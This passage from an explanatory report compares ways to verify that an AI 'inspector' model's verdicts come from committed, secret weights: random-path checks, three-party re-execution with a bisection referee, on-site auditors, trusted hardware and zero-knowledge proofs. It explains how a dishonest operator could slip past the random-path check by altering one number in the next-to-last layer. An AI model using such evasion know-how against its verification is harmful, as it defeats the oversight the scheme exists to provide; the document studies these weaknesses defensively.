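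But each check reveals the weights used to compute the number being checked, typically 4,096 of them in this model. With several such checks in each of 32 blocks, one path could reveal hundreds of thousands of weights, and tens of thousands of paths could reveal much of the model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge and expect the scheme would still be much faster than current proofs. Until somebody builds that version, the scheme is poorly suited to an inspector whose weights must stay secret.

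Its protection against cheating is also limited, because it is designed to catch an operator that runs a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues say the protection covers every kind of cheating if the model has only two possible outputs, as the inspector does, because the only possible lie is the opposite answer.

Checking random paths seems unlikely to catch a dishonest operator. The operator could run the April version correctly, change one number in the next-to-last layer until the verdict flipped, and commit to the resulting list of numbers. Only the changed number would fail its check. If that layer has 4,096 numbers, a random path would reach the changed one once in 4,096 attempts on average, and every attempt would reveal more weights.

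### Several operators, or one auditor

The operator could also give the weights to two other parties, and all three could run the inspector on every record. This requires no cryptographic proofs and takes only three times the ordinary computation. If the model uses only integer arithmetic, honest parties always get the same verdict.

Anchuri and colleagues describe how a referee can find out which of two disagreeing servers is wrong without repeating the whole run, provided at least one of them is honest. The referee compares their results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeatedly halving the disputed part narrows a billion steps to one in 30 rounds, and the referee only has to recompute that step. The drawback is that any of the three parties could leak the weights, and the companies might never find out which one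 did.

An auditor with full access is the simplest alternative. It can read the weights, run any test, look for hidden filters and interview the engineers, which no proof can do. But an auditor that approves the weights still doesn't know which model runs after it leaves, so it has to stay on site or make unannounced visits.

AI companies have recently promised something similar. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These pledges concern oversight of the companies' own AI development, but an evaluator embedded with the inspector's operator could watch the live system similarly.

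Franzese and colleagues doubt that firms will accept audits that expose their models and data, because the firms could lose a competitive advantage and may break privacy laws. The pledges suggest that firms will accept such audits under enough pressure. The inspector's operator has no product to protect, so its main worry would be that the auditor might leak the weights to an inspected company.

| Method | Extra cost | Who else could learn the weights | Whom the companies must trust |
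|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | at least 72 times the ordinary GPU time with FlashProve | nobody | whoever reviewed the proof software |
| Trusted hardware | about 20% on an H100 | the machine's host, if it can break the hardware | the manufacturer and anyone with physical access |
| Re-execution by three parties | two extra runs per record | the two other parties | at least one party to compute honestly |
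| Lightweight checks, Anchuri and colleagues | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, for seven billion parameters | the checkers, bit by bit | the operator not to forge intermediate numbers |
| Auditor with full access | staff on site | the auditor | the auditor's honesty and skill |

### Hardware for verdicts, proofs for updates

The companies could combine zero-knowledge proofs with trusted hardware. Each month, the operator would prove in zero knowledge that the update meets the specification. Trusted hardware would then sign the daily verdicts and confirm that they came from the weights behind the same commitment. Because the proofs take more computation, they would cover only a few thousand test records, and the hardware would handle everything else.

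Others have proposed similar combinations. Ansari mentions research that uses trusted hardware to spread out the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. The developers of the hidden test words suggest one computationally heavy proof at the start, to show that the table of correct scores is right, and quick comparisons after that.

One objection is that this division doesn't give the companies two layers of protection, because an operator that could forge the hardware's signature could ignore the earlier proofs. The companies would also have to review two systems instead of one, plus the step that links them, in which the program inside the hardware checks that the weights it loaded match the commitment.

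Zero-knowledge proofs of some verdicts would partly address the first objection. If the operator also had to prove every accusation and a random sample of the other verdicts, it could no longer make a false accusation by breaking the hardware, and it would risk discovery if it hid many violations.

Rival states have a further reason to object, because the hardware's signature depends on a manufacturer's key. A state may suspect that its rival can obtain that key or already has a way into the processor. Ansari found no mechanism in his taxonomy adequate against a highly capable state running the system. Rival states might therefore insist on a zero-knowledge proof for every verdict, despite the extra computation.

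The twelve companies may not need the hardware either, if FlashProve can handle their inspector. Hardware would be more useful for a large dense model, for logs too long for FlashProve's window, or for a company that can't wait nine seconds for a proved verdict.
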